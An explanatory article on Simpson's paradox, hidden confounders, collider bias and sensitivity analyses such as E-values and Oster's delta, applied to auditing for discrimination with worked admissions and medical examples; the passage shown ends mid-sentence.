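# Hidden confounders, Simpson's paradox and causal tests for bias

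## What are Simpson's paradox, a confounder and a causal graph?

An audit for discrimination checks whether a decision process or model, such as university admissions, police stops or loan-screening software, treats groups unfairly. The auditor usually starts from records of past decisions and compares outcomes across a protected attribute, the characteristic whose influence is in question, such as sex or race. The same records can show bias against a group or in its favour, depending on what the auditor holds fixed. In Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, for example, men had the higher admission rate overall but no such advantage in most departments. Both comparisons can be arithmetically correct, and choosing between them requires knowledge of what causes what, which a table of decisions does not contain.

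Simpson's paradox is an association that holds in a whole population but reverses or disappears within every subgroup. Karl Pearson and his co-authors described a related effect in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. According to *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013), a complete reversal first appeared in a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The effect is named after Edward Simpson, whose 1951 paper described it, and Colin Blyth added the word "paradox" in 1972.

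### The arithmetic of a reversal

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) gives an example with 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, by ten percentage points, but less often among men and among women, by ten points in each group. Lindley and Novick suggest multiplying every count by 10,000, which leaves all the percentages unchanged, so small numbers do not cause the reversal.

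The explanation lies in the sizes of the groups. An overall recovery rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, and the weights differ between the two columns. Men make up 30 of the 40 treated patients but only 10 of the 40 untreated ones:

- Treated: 0.60 × 30/40 + 0.20 × 10/40 = 0.50
- Untreated: 0.70 × 10/40 + 0.30 × 30/40 = 0.40

Men recover far more often than women whether or not they take the treatment, so having more men in a column raises its average recovery rate. If each column had held 20 men and 20 women, with the same recovery rates within each sex, the average would have been 40% for treated patients and 50% for untreated patients. The pooled comparison would have agreed with the comparisons within each sex.

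A reversal requires two conditions. First, Lindley and Novick prove that the third variable, here sex, must be associated with both treatment and recovery. If men and women had been equally likely to get the treatment, no reversal could have occurred. Second, the range of subgroup recovery rates with treatment must overlap the range without it. In the table, the treated rates run from 20% to 60% and the untreated rates from 30% to 70%, so the overall rate can be higher for treated patients even though they recover less often within each sex. If untreated women had recovered at 65%, every untreated group would have done better than every treated group, and no mixture of men and women could have put the treatment ahead.

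In *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) randomly generated tables of three yes-or-no variables and found a full reversal in about 4.3% of them. Earlier simulations, which drew the probabilities differently, gave 1.7% and 2.7%. These figures are a poor guide to audits because real tables are not random draws, and an auditor with dozens of recorded variables can split the data in many ways, any of which might produce a reversal.

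### Two stories for the same numbers

Suppose first that the table is a medical record, as it appears to be. Lindley and Novick imagine a doctor who distrusted the treatment and was reluctant to give it to women, whose chances of recovery were poor anyway. A new patient arrives, and the doctor does not know the patient's sex. (Lindley and Novick concede that this is odd and suggest substituting a genetic trait that is hard to determine.) The pooled row favors treating the patient. But the patient is either a man or a woman, and the treatment goes with a lower recovery rate for both. As Novick later pointed out, it would be absurd to treat patients only when their sex is unknown. The table split by sex is the right one here, and it counts against the treatment.

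The same numbers can describe a different case, in which the treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety gives a high yield in 50% of cases and the black variety in 40%, but the white variety does worse both among tall plants and among short ones. A farmer should still sow the white variety, because the variety affects height. 75% of white plants grow tall, against 25% of black ones, and tall plants yield well. Comparing only plants of equal height would leave out this advantage. The farmer can choose the variety at sowing time but not the height, so the pooled table is the right one to use.

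In both stories, the pooled advantage of ten points is the sum of a ten-point disadvantage inside each subgroup and a twenty-point gain from the different mix of subgroups. In the medical story, the twenty-point gain is an artefact of the doctor's choices, and giving the treatment to more people would not reproduce it. In the plant story, sowing white seed causes the gain, so the farmer will get it at harvest.

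Lindley and Novick avoided causal language because the concept of causation, "although widely used, does not seem to be well-defined", and relied instead on exchangeability. Roughly, a new case is exchangeable with a set of recorded cases if relabelling them all would leave one's probabilities unchanged. If the set is large enough, the frequency of an outcome in it can then serve as the probability of that outcome in the new case. They judged a new patient exchangeable with past patients of the same sex and treatment, and a new plant exchangeable with past plants of the same variety. These judgements still seem to rest on causes, because Lindley and Novick's own advice was to worry about factors that exist before the treatment is allocated and not about those that the allocation influences. Pearl reports that Lindley later regretted having avoided causal language.

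Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan object that, in the plant example, colour probably does not make a plant tall; more plausibly, an unrecorded genotype affects both colour and height. This may matter little to the farmer, who gets the genotype along with the colour when buying white seed. But a breeder who altered only the colour gene would have no reason to expect the extra height, and could be badly misled by the pooled table. The right table therefore depends on the action being considered and on causes that may not have been recorded.

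### Causal graphs and their vocabulary

A causal graph is a diagram that makes such assumptions explicit. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The medical story has the arrows sex → treatment, sex → recovery and treatment → recovery. The plant story has variety → height, height → yield and variety → yield. The usual kind of causal graph is called a "directed acyclic graph" because no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

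The remaining terms describe positions in a causal graph or ways of using one. Several of the examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | A variable that affects two others and so makes them vary together even if neither affects the other | Heavy drinking leads people to sleep in their clothes and to wake with a headache |
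| Hidden confounder | A confounder that is missing from the data | The genotype, if it affects both colour and height and nobody recorded it |
| Mediator | A variable through which one variable affects another | Plant height carries part of the effect of variety on yield |
| Collider | A variable that two others affect; looking within one of its values can make those two vary together | "At least one tail" depends on both of two coins |
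| Conditioning | Comparing only cases that share a value of some variable, by splitting the data or by a regression control | Comparing treated men with untreated men |
| Total effect | The whole effect of one variable on another, along all causal paths | Everything a birth control pill does to the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) |
| Direct effect | The part of an effect that does not pass through the named mediators | What the pill does to that risk other than by preventing pregnancy |
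| Causal sufficiency | The assumption that the data include every common cause of two recorded variables | The medical graph needs it to be true that no unrecorded illness affects both treatment and recovery |

The collider is the least intuitive of these. If we toss two fair coins together many times, their results are independent. But suppose we discard every toss in which both came up heads. Among the remaining tosses, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second, while after a tail on the first, the second is equally likely to be heads or tails. Neither coin affects the other, so this association comes entirely from the selection. Conditioning on a collider can therefore create an association, whereas conditioning on a confounder removes the one it produced.

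Total and direct effects can differ in sign without any error in the data. In a 1976 example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, the contraceptive pill promotes thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but also reduces it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. A woman who wants to know how the pill will change her overall risk needs the total effect and should not condition on pregnancy, while someone studying the chemical needs the direct effect. The same choice arises in studying discrimination. If an applicant's race has limited her access to qualifications and an employer rejects her for lacking them, race has affected the hiring decision, but only indirectly, through her qualifications.

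Causal sufficiency is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, although some methods for learning graphs from data can test or relax it. More data of the same kind cannot settle whether the medical graph or the plant graph is correct. The plant graph can generate any table that the medical graph can, so a perfect fit to the data is no evidence for one over the other.

### Back-door adjustment

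Once we have a causal graph, we can use a rule to decide which variables to condition on. Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, distinguishes two kinds of path between a treatment X and an outcome Y. Causal paths follow the arrows from X to Y and carry X's effect on Y. Back-door paths begin with an arrow into X and carry association that is not due to X's effect. In the medical graph, treatment ← sex → recovery is a back-door path.

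The back-door criterion names a sufficient condition for removing the unwanted association. A set of recorded variables Z will do if X affects nothing in Z, even indirectly, and if conditioning on Z blocks every back-door path. Conditioning on a confounder blocks the path through it. A collider blocks its path without any help, and conditioning on the collider, or on something it affects, can open the path. When Z meets the criterion, the total effect follows from the adjustment formula:

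P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The expression do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x, as an experimenter would, rather than merely observing it. To calculate the outcome rate under do(x), we take the outcome rate among cases with treatment x in each subgroup, weight it by that subgroup's share of the whole population, and add up the results. An ordinary pooled rate instead weights each subgroup by its share of the cases with treatment x, and this difference in weights allowed the reversal.

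In the medical table, half of the 80 patients are men. The formula gives a recovery rate of 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.40 with treatment and 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.50 without it, so the treatment lowers recovery by ten percentage points. In the plant graph, no arrow enters variety, so there is no back-door path to block. Z is therefore empty, and the pooled rates of 50% and 40% are correct. Adjusting for height would give 40% and 50%, which is the wrong answer to the farmer's question because variety affects height.

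Conditioning on a variable can introduce bias even if the variable comes before the treatment. Pearl gives a graph in which this happens. Suppose that income affects both a patient's score on a screening test and access to treatment, and that an inherited condition affects both the score and recovery. The score is then a collider on a path between treatment and recovery, and conditioning on it opens that path, even if the test took place years before treatment. Adjusting for another variable can also reverse the result of an earlier adjustment. In another of Pearl's illustrations, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the analyst also splits by parental income.

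An effect is identified if the assumed graph and unlimited data would determine it exactly. Back-door adjustment is one way to identify an effect. If an unrecorded variable keeps a back-door path open, the pooled and split tables may both give the wrong answer.

### Is the paradox about causes at all?

Some philosophers think Simpson's paradox can be explained without causation. *Simpson's Paradox and Causality*, by Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues, argues that causality matters only for deciding what to do about the reversal, not for explaining why it seems paradoxical or what conditions produce it. One example supporting this view uses two bags of marbles. In each bag, the ratio of red to blue is higher among the big marbles than among the small ones, but when the bags are combined, the ratio can be higher among the small marbles. People find this surprising even though no treatment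 is involved. In a survey of university students described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% correctly answered that the ratios in the subgroups do not determine the ratio in the whole.

Pearl (2016), in *Simpson's Paradox*, replies by separating the reversal, which is arithmetic, from the paradox, which is the sense that something impossible has happened. Students get used to arithmetical oddities after a few examples, but the drug table keeps bothering people. He argues that this is because they read it causally, as a drug that harms men and harms women but helps people in general. Such a drug is impossible, because an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup, without changing the subgroups' relative sizes, must also raise it in the whole population. On this view, the puzzle arises only when people read the numbers as effects, and it goes away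 once they stop reading the pooled difference that way.

Psychology experiments have not yet shown whether that is the true source of the surprise. The disagreement makes little practical difference to an audit, because Bandyopadhyay and colleagues accept that causes matter when one has to act. Dong, Cai and Zhao give a more useful caution in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*. They regard the marbles as a valid but minor counterexample, because it depends on a strong accidental association between bag and marble size. They are more concerned about reversals that need a causal explanation but involve no confounding, even in a broad sense that includes mishandled mediators and colliders. Chance associations, badly chosen aggregate variables and cases that influence one another can all produce such reversals. A graph of three variables and three arrows would not reveal any of these problems.

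## How can a hidden confounder reverse the result inside every group?

In the medical story, splitting the patients by sex gave the right answer because sex was the only confounder and the doctor had recorded it. If the records omit a confounder, the split table can be wrong by the same amount in every group. A university that penalises women can then seem to favour them in every department.

### Two places where the confounder can sit

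A hidden confounder may affect both the protected attribute and the outcome. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, imagine an automated hiring system suspected of favouring candidates with certain political beliefs. Socio-economic status affects both candidates' politics and their chances of selection, because richer candidates can afford better universities and costly training. If richer candidates tend to be conservative, the system will select conservatives more often even if it does not use their politics. The causal graph contains the back-door path belief ← status → selection, which stays open if nobody recorded status. Splitting the candidates by job does not close the path if the conservatives applying for each job are still richer on average. A system that slightly penalised conservatives could then appear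 to favour them in every job category.

This route requires something that affects the attribute itself, which is plausible for political belief but much less so for sex. Race is a harder case. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2022) doubt that many measurable variables come before a person's race. But their causal graph includes a history of racism that makes Black Americans more likely to be born into poor families, so race and family circumstances can be correlated at birth.

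A hidden confounder may instead affect a mediator and the outcome without being related to the protected attribute. Suppose an applicant's sex affects which department she applies to, and her preparation affects both her choice of department and her chance of admission. Department is then a collider on the path sex → department ← preparation → admission. Even if men and women are equally well prepared overall, comparing them within the same department opens this path. Auditors have a good reason to make that comparison, because department is also a mediator and they want the direct effect of sex. The statistician William Kruskal made this objection to the original Berkeley analysis. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), fairness research that allows for hidden confounding has mostly considered confounders of the protected attribute,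 which is a different problem.

### Two departments and a missing column

A hypothetical university illustrates the second route. It has two departments and receives applications from 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and half of each sex is well prepared. Each department admits 60% of prepared men and 20% of unprepared men, but 55% of prepared women and 15% of unprepared women. Every woman's chance of admission is therefore five percentage points lower than that of an equally prepared man.

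| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1, prepared | 540 of 900 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| Department 1, unprepared | 120 of 600 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Department 2, prepared | 60 of 100 (60%) | 330 of 600 (55%) |
| Department 2, unprepared | 80 of 400 (20%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |

Now suppose that the university kept no record of preparation. An auditor would see only this:

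| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 660 of 1,500 (44%) | 235 of 500 (47%) | +3 points |
| Department 2 | 140 of 500 (28%) | 465 of 1,500 (31%) | +3 points |
| Both | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | −5 points |

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, and the usual way of resolving it gives the wrong answer. The auditor would notice that women mostly applied to the department with the lower admission rates, treat department as a mediator, condition on it, and report a small preference for women in both departments, even though both actually penalise women.

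The error arises because prepared applicants are more likely to apply to department 1 and women are less likely to. Of the few women who do apply there, 80% are well prepared, against 60% of the men. In department 2, 40% of the women are prepared, against only 20% of the men. So in each department the auditor compares a better-prepared group of women with a less-prepared group of men, although the two sexes are equally well prepared in the university as a whole.

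In this example, the pooled gap of −5 points equals the true penalty, but this depends on the two departments being equally strict towards applicants of the same sex and preparation.

### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. In either department, the men's admission rate is 20% plus 40 points times the share of men who are prepared. The women's rate is 15% plus 40 points times the share of women who are prepared. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

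observed gap = −5 + 40 × (share of women prepared − share of men prepared)

The shares differ by 0.20 in both departments, so preparation adds 40 × 0.20 = 8 points, and −5 + 8 = +3.

The same result holds for linear regression in general, where economists call it omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, derive it by comparing two regressions. With A for admission, S for sex (1 for a woman), X for the recorded controls and U for the hidden variable, the regression the auditor would like to run is

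A = τS + βX + γU + error

The auditor has to leave out U and gets a different coefficient on S, which we can call τ_short. To find it, first remove from A, S and U whatever X linearly predicts, and call the remainders A\*, S\* and U\*. By a standard theorem of regression algebra, τ_short is the slope of A\* on S\*:

τ_short = cov(S\*, A\*) / var(S\*)

= cov(S\*, τS\* + γU\*) / var(S\*)

= τ + γ × cov(S\*, U\*) / var(S\*)

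= τ + γδ

The error term drops out in the second line because least squares makes it uncorrelated with S\*. The bias is therefore γδ, where γ is the difference in admission between prepared and unprepared applicants of the same sex in the same department, and δ is the difference in preparation between women and men within departments. In the example, τ = −0.05, γ = 0.40 and δ = 0.20.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) stresses that δ is the imbalance that remains after adjustment for the recorded variables. In the second route's example, δ is zero without controls because half of each sex is prepared, so leaving out preparation causes no bias. Adding department to the regression creates an imbalance and raises δ to 0.20. In the hiring example, δ is already above zero in the pooled data. If 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals came from rich families, and a rich background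 raised the chance of selection by 40 points, the same +8 would appear before the auditor split the data into groups.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning. Cinelli and Hazlett warn against reading γ as the causal effect of the hidden variable. If prepared applicants also tend to have better letters of recommendation, and the letters are missing from the records too, γ will include some of the letters' influence. The bias depends only on the product, so a hidden variable that matters a great deal to admission adds no bias if it is equally common among the men and women being compared. In the example, any product above five points changes the sign of the result.

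### Three models for the same table

We can say that the split table is wrong because we know how the invented university works. A university with no hidden confounder could have produced exactly the same counts, so an auditor who has only the records could not tell that the table is wrong.

Suppose preparation has no effect on anything and the departments really do prefer women by three percentage points. Department 1 admits 44% of men and 47% of women, while the stricter department 2 admits 28% and 31%. As before, let a quarter of women and three quarters of men apply to department 1. Overall, 0.75 × 44 + 0.25 × 28 = 40% of men get in, and 0.25 × 47 + 0.75 × 31 = 35% of women. Every cell of the auditor's table is unchanged. The five-point pooled gap now arises because women apply more often to the stricter department, which lowers their overall admission rate by eight points, while the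 preference raises it by three.

A third university could produce the table without treating men and women differently. It would have the same applicants as the original example, but preparation would raise the chance of admission by 15 points instead of 40. Regardless of sex, department 1 would admit 50% of prepared applicants and 35% of the others, and department 2 would admit 40% and 25%. Because women are better prepared within each department, their admission rate in each would be 15 × 0.20 = 3 points higher than men's, which is the entire observed gap.

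| | First university | Second university | Third university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of being a woman | −5 points | +3 points | 0 |
| Effect of preparation on admission | 40 points | 0 | 15 points |
| Extra strictness of department 2 | 0 | 16 points | 10 points |
| Change in women admitted if departments judged them as they judge men | +100 | −60 | 0 |

The difference matters because a reform that made the departments apply the men's standard to women would admit 100 more women at the first university and 60 fewer at the second, as the last row shows. As with the medical and plant graphs, more records of the same kind would not help anyone predict which result the reform would have.

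Bhadane and colleagues use such a table to bound the direct effect of sex on admission to a given department if everyone applied there. Their bounds allow for any hidden confounder of department and admission, but assume there is no hidden confounder of sex. We can work out the bounds for department 1 by hand. Of all 2,000 women, 11.75% applied to department 1 and got in. Another 75% never applied there, and the department might have admitted all of them or none, so the women's admission rate if they had all applied could be anywhere from 11.75% to 86.75%. For men, the range is 33% to 58%. The direct effect (the women's rate minus the men's) could therefore range from −46 points (11.75 − 58) to +54 (86.75 − 33). In department 2, the range is −59 to +41.

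These ranges are very wide, partly because they allow hidden variables that almost completely determine admission. An auditor who knows something about admissions can usually rule out the extremes. But ruling out every model on one side of zero would take a lot of outside knowledge, and the three universities above don't depend on extreme assumptions.

### When the pooled table is wrong too

In the original example, the pooled table gave the right answer where the split table failed, but this was a coincidence that a small change removes. Suppose department 2 becomes stricter and admits ten percentage points fewer of every kind of applicant: 50% of prepared men, 10% of unprepared men, 45% of prepared women and 5% of unprepared women. The departments still penalise women by five points.

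Department 2 now admits 18% of men and 21% of women, so the gap within each department stays at +3 points. Overall, 37.5% of men and 27.5% of women get in. The pooled gap has doubled to −10 points, and neither table shows the true gap of −5 points.

The pooled table correctly shows how much being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of admission at this university, for whatever reason. Nothing confounds sex and admission in this example, so the total effect of sex is −10 points. Half of that is the departments' penalty. The other half arises because women are 50 points more likely than men to apply to department 2, where an applicant's chances are now ten points lower. Neither table can be used to tell whether the admissions committees discriminate.

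If department 2 instead becomes ten points more lenient, it admits 38% of men and 41% of women, and the university admits 850 men and 850 women overall. An auditor would then find equality overall and a slight preference for women in both departments, even though both committees still penalise women by five points.

### Which way does the error point?

An auditor who cannot measure preparation may still know something about how people choose departments, and that can be enough to determine the direction of the error. Assume that preparation helps applicants and that men and women are equally well prepared overall. The within-department comparison will then flatter women if the women in a department are better prepared than the men, which happens exactly when

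P(department | woman, prepared) / P(department | man, prepared) > P(department | woman, unprepared) / P(department | man, unprepared)

We divide women's chance of applying to the department by men's, first among prepared people and then among unprepared people. The error favours women if this ratio is higher among the prepared, and goes against them if it is lower. If the two ratios are equal, there is no error. The error arises because applicants are a filtered sample of everyone who might have applied. If preparation multiplies women's chance of applying by a larger factor than men's, the filter raises the proportion of women who are prepared more than the proportion of men who are.

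| | Prepared: women's rate / men's rate | Unprepared: women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to department 1 | 40% / 90% = 0.44 | 10% / 60% = 0.17 |
| Applying to department 2 | 60% / 10% = 6.00 | 90% / 40% = 2.25 |

The ratio is higher among the prepared in both rows, so the error favours women in both departments, as we found.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, prove the same condition and also give the exact size of the imbalance. Let q be the share of people who are prepared, and write w₁ and w₀ for the chances that a prepared and an unprepared woman apply to the department, with m₁ and m₀ for men. Then

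δ = q(1 − q)(w₁m₀ − w₀m₁) / (share of women applying × share of men applying)

For department 1 this gives 0.25 × (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.20. The calculation for department 2 also gives 0.20.

The comparison has to use ratios. Among both prepared and unprepared applicants, women are 50 percentage points less likely than men to apply to department 1. An auditor who looked only at differences would conclude that sex and preparation act separately on the choice of department and might expect no error. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) also uses ratios to determine whether selection pushes an association up or down.

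Each department also needs a separate check. Suppose that 30% of prepared women and 20% of unprepared women apply to department 1, while men apply at the same rates as before. Women now apply to department 1 at one third of the men's rate, whether prepared or not. Its male and female applicants are therefore equally well prepared (60% of each), and the observed gap there is the true −5. In department 2, 47% of female applicants are prepared but only 20% of male applicants are, and the observed gap rises to almost +6. The auditor would conclude that one department penalises women and the other favours them, although the two behave identically.

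Nguyen and colleagues show that knowing only the direction of each effect is sometimes enough to tell how the sexes differ in preparation in at least one of two departments. Suppose better preparation makes both men and women more likely to choose a department, while being a woman makes people less likely to choose it at every level of preparation. Women must then be better prepared than men in at least one of the two departments. If both effects instead point in the same direction, women must be less prepared than men in at least one.

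Their examples, adapted from a 1946 paper by Joseph Berkson, show that the direction of the bias is hard to guess without numbers. In an imaginary population of ten million, diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated, and each makes a hospital stay more likely. In one version, people with both conditions appear in the hospital sample more often than multiplying the two separate effects would predict, and diabetic patients there have 1.5 times the odds of gallbladder disease that other patients have. In the other version, people with both conditions appear less often than predicted, and the odds are only 0.31 times as high. Researchers who study police stops similarly disagree about whether the factors that lead officers to stop people make the recorded stops understate or overstate racial bias.

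So far we have assumed that men and women are equally well prepared overall. Within each department of the example, filtering multiplies the ratio of women's odds of being prepared to men's by 8/3. If women in the whole applicant pool had only 3/8 of the men's odds, and chose departments as before, the two imbalances would cancel, so the split table would show the true penalty and the pooled table would exaggerate it. An auditor therefore needs to know how well prepared the men and women in the applicant pool are, as well as how they choose departments.

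### Reversals in real data

The same difficulty affects attempts to explain real gaps between groups. Park and colleagues ask how much of the difference in heart health between Black women and white men would disappear if the two groups had the same education. Answering this requires assuming that no omitted variable affects both education and heart health, and no test on the data can confirm that assumption. They give examples of possible omitted variables, including a genetic factor and the experience of discrimination. Discrimination would itself result from belonging to the group, so it would be associated with the protected attribute even before conditioning on education.

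Studies of newborn deaths have repeatedly produced reversals of this kind. In the best-known example, smoking during pregnancy is harmful, yet among babies of low birth weight, those born to smokers die less often than those born to non-smokers. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* gives the usual explanation. A smoker's baby may be small because she smoked, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be far more dangerous. Researchers have found similar patterns among preterm babies when comparing twins with single babies and Black babies with white babies. Someone who saw only the last comparison could mistake it for evidence that Black infants have an advantage.

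Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, examined preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, in records of 203,990 American births. Preeclampsia raised the risk of stillbirth or death in the first month by an estimated 56%. It also made preterm birth (before 37 weeks) much more common, occurring in 38% of affected pregnancies compared with 10% of others. But when they separated the effect that passes through preterm birth from the rest, the remaining direct effect appeared to lower the risk by 40%. At almost every week of gestation, babies in affected pregnancies died less often than babies in other pregnancies.

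They then tried to remove the reversal by adjusting for three other complications that can lead to both early birth and death: separation of the placenta, poor growth and infection of the membranes. The apparent reduction in risk shrank only from 40% to 36%. When they treated the three complications as additional mediators instead, the reduction grew to 47%. Recording more variables therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate, at least if the important confounder is still missing.

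The right answer in this case is unknown, unlike in the example of the invented university. Some researchers have proposed that the protection is real, because the stress of preeclampsia might speed up the baby's lung development, but others dispute this. Loh and Ananth calculated that a hidden confounder could turn the direct effect harmful, but only if it strongly influenced mortality. They consider the paradox unresolved.

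## How strong must a hidden confounder be to change the sign?

A sensitivity analysis calculates how a conclusion changes as the assumed strength of a hidden confounder increases. The method grew out of the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might both lead people to smoke and give them cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that, since smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to account for the difference. They thought this implausible. Zhang and Small (2026) add in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that Fisher was partly right. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, but among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies multiplies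 the odds of cancer by only 1.7.

### Cornfield's condition and the E-value

Suppose that smoking is harmless and the gene explains the whole association. If only people with the gene developed lung cancer, the cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers would be proportional to the share of carriers in each group, so a ninefold difference in cancer would require a ninefold difference in carriers. If some people without the gene also develop cancer, the two rates move closer together, and the gene must be distributed even more unequally to produce the same ninefold difference. The gene would also need a large effect on cancer, multiplying the risk by nine even if every smoker and no non-smoker carried it.

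Suppose the observed outcome rate in one group is R times the rate in the other. A hidden factor multiplies the outcome rate by m and is k times as common in the group with the higher rate. The factor can explain the whole difference only if k ≥ R, which is Cornfield's condition, and m ≥ R, its companion. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives a version for odds.

The original argument assumed a single yes-or-no confounder. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed that restriction and found a stricter condition. For a confounder with many values, they define k as the largest ratio between the groups in the frequency of any one value, and m as the largest ratio of outcome rates between any two values within either group. To bring an observed ratio R down to a true ratio T, the confounder must satisfy

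km / (k + m − 1) ≥ R / T

To explain the association away completely, set T = 1. If k and m are equal, the condition becomes k² − 2Rk + R ≥ 0, and solving for k gives the E-value:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding proposed the name "E-value" in 2017, according to *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026). For an observed ratio of 2.5, the E-value is 2.5 + √(2.5 × 1.5) = 4.44. A hidden confounder could explain the association away if it were 4.44 times as common in one group and multiplied the outcome rate by 4.44. A stronger effect can offset a weaker imbalance, so a confounder that is only three times as common would have to multiply the outcome rate by at least ten.

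A confounder only slightly stronger than the E-value is enough for the true ratio to be just below 1, so on this scale the threshold for changing the sign is the same as the threshold for reaching zero effect. A larger reversal takes a stronger confounder. For an observed ratio of 2.5 to reflect a true ratio of 0.8, k and m, if equal, would each have to be at least 5.70.

In department 1 of the invented university, 47% of women and 44% of men got in, a ratio of 1.07, so the E-value is only 1.34. Preparation was 1.33 times as common among the women there (80% against 60%) and multiplied women's chance of admission by 3.67. The formula then gives 1.22, more than enough to reverse a ratio of 1.07. The 1.33 is slightly below the E-value, so an auditor should not dismiss a confounder merely because it is spread fairly evenly between women and men. The inequality is arithmetic, so it applies here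 even though the imbalance came from conditioning on department.

The E-value also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 1.06 and the E-value is 1.30. The refusal rates are 5% and 10%, so their ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. Both calculations are valid, because a factor that barely changes the chance of approval in relative terms can greatly change the chance of refusal. But an auditor who reports only the larger E-value will make the finding look more secure. *Cornfields conditions* recommends working with simple differences, which are the same size for approvals and refusals. By the omitted-variable formula, a hidden factor that produces the whole gap by itself must differ between the groups by at least as many percentage points as the gap, and must change the outcome rate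 by at least that much too.

### What counts as a strong confounder?

An E-value is a threshold, and *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that it does not give the probability that a confounder exceeds that threshold. The paper proposes calculating this probability, but the result depends partly on what the analyst assumes about confounders before seeing the data.

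A large association can be entirely due to confounding. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study in which Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin C patients lived for about 210 days on average and the others for about 50. But the study had not recorded the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had judged the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials later found no effect on survival. An auditor of lending who lacks applicants' credit histories has a similar problem, because credit history is one of the main reasons for the decisions.

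One way to judge a threshold is to compare the hidden factor with recorded ones. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends this, and also asks researchers to name the confounders they suspect and to report an E-value for the confidence interval. In one of Zhang and Small's examples, losing a sibling is associated with 0.52 fewer years of education among surviving sisters. The researchers did not know whether the dead sibling had been disabled, which might have affected both the death and the sister's schooling. They did record whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which is associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability lowers the sister's schooling by no more than that, it cannot account for the whole 0.52, because a yes-or-no factor can differ between two groups by at most 100 percentage points. Sampling error makes the comparison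 less conclusive, because the confidence intervals for the two coefficients overlap slightly.

### Oster's delta

The economist Emily Oster developed a widely used version of this comparison, building on work by Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber. Economists had long reasoned that if adding good controls to a regression barely changes the coefficient of interest, adding the missing ones would probably not change it much either, and Oster turned this reasoning into a formula. Masten and Poirier (2026), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found that 31 papers in five leading economics journals used or cited her method for this purpose between 2019 and 2021.

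In the regression from the previous section, A = τS + βX + γU + error, the recorded controls contribute βX to the outcome and the hidden variable contributes γU. Oster's delta compares how strongly each contribution is related to S:

delta = [cov(S, γU) / var(γU)] ÷ [cov(S, βX) / var(βX)]

This delta differs from the δ in the omitted-variable formula, which measured only the imbalance in U. The numerator is called selection on unobservables and the denominator selection on observables. A delta of zero means that U causes no bias. Researchers usually report the delta at which τ would be zero, and treat a result as robust if this number is above 1 in absolute value, because they think the hidden variables are unlikely to matter more than the recorded ones.

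The calculation also needs a value for the share of the outcome's variation that the full regression would explain. The usual choices are 100%, or 1.3 times the share that the recorded variables explain. The calculation assumes that U is uncorrelated with the recorded controls. This assumption is false at the invented university, where prepared applicants tend to choose department 1, and it would be false in most audits.

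### Why the sign can change before the effect reaches zero

With Oster's delta, an estimate can change sign without passing through zero. Masten and Poirier show that a small delta can be compatible with an effect of the opposite sign, even when an effect of exactly zero would require a very large delta.

Let B be the bias, τ_short − τ. Under Oster's assumptions, B must satisfy an equation of the form

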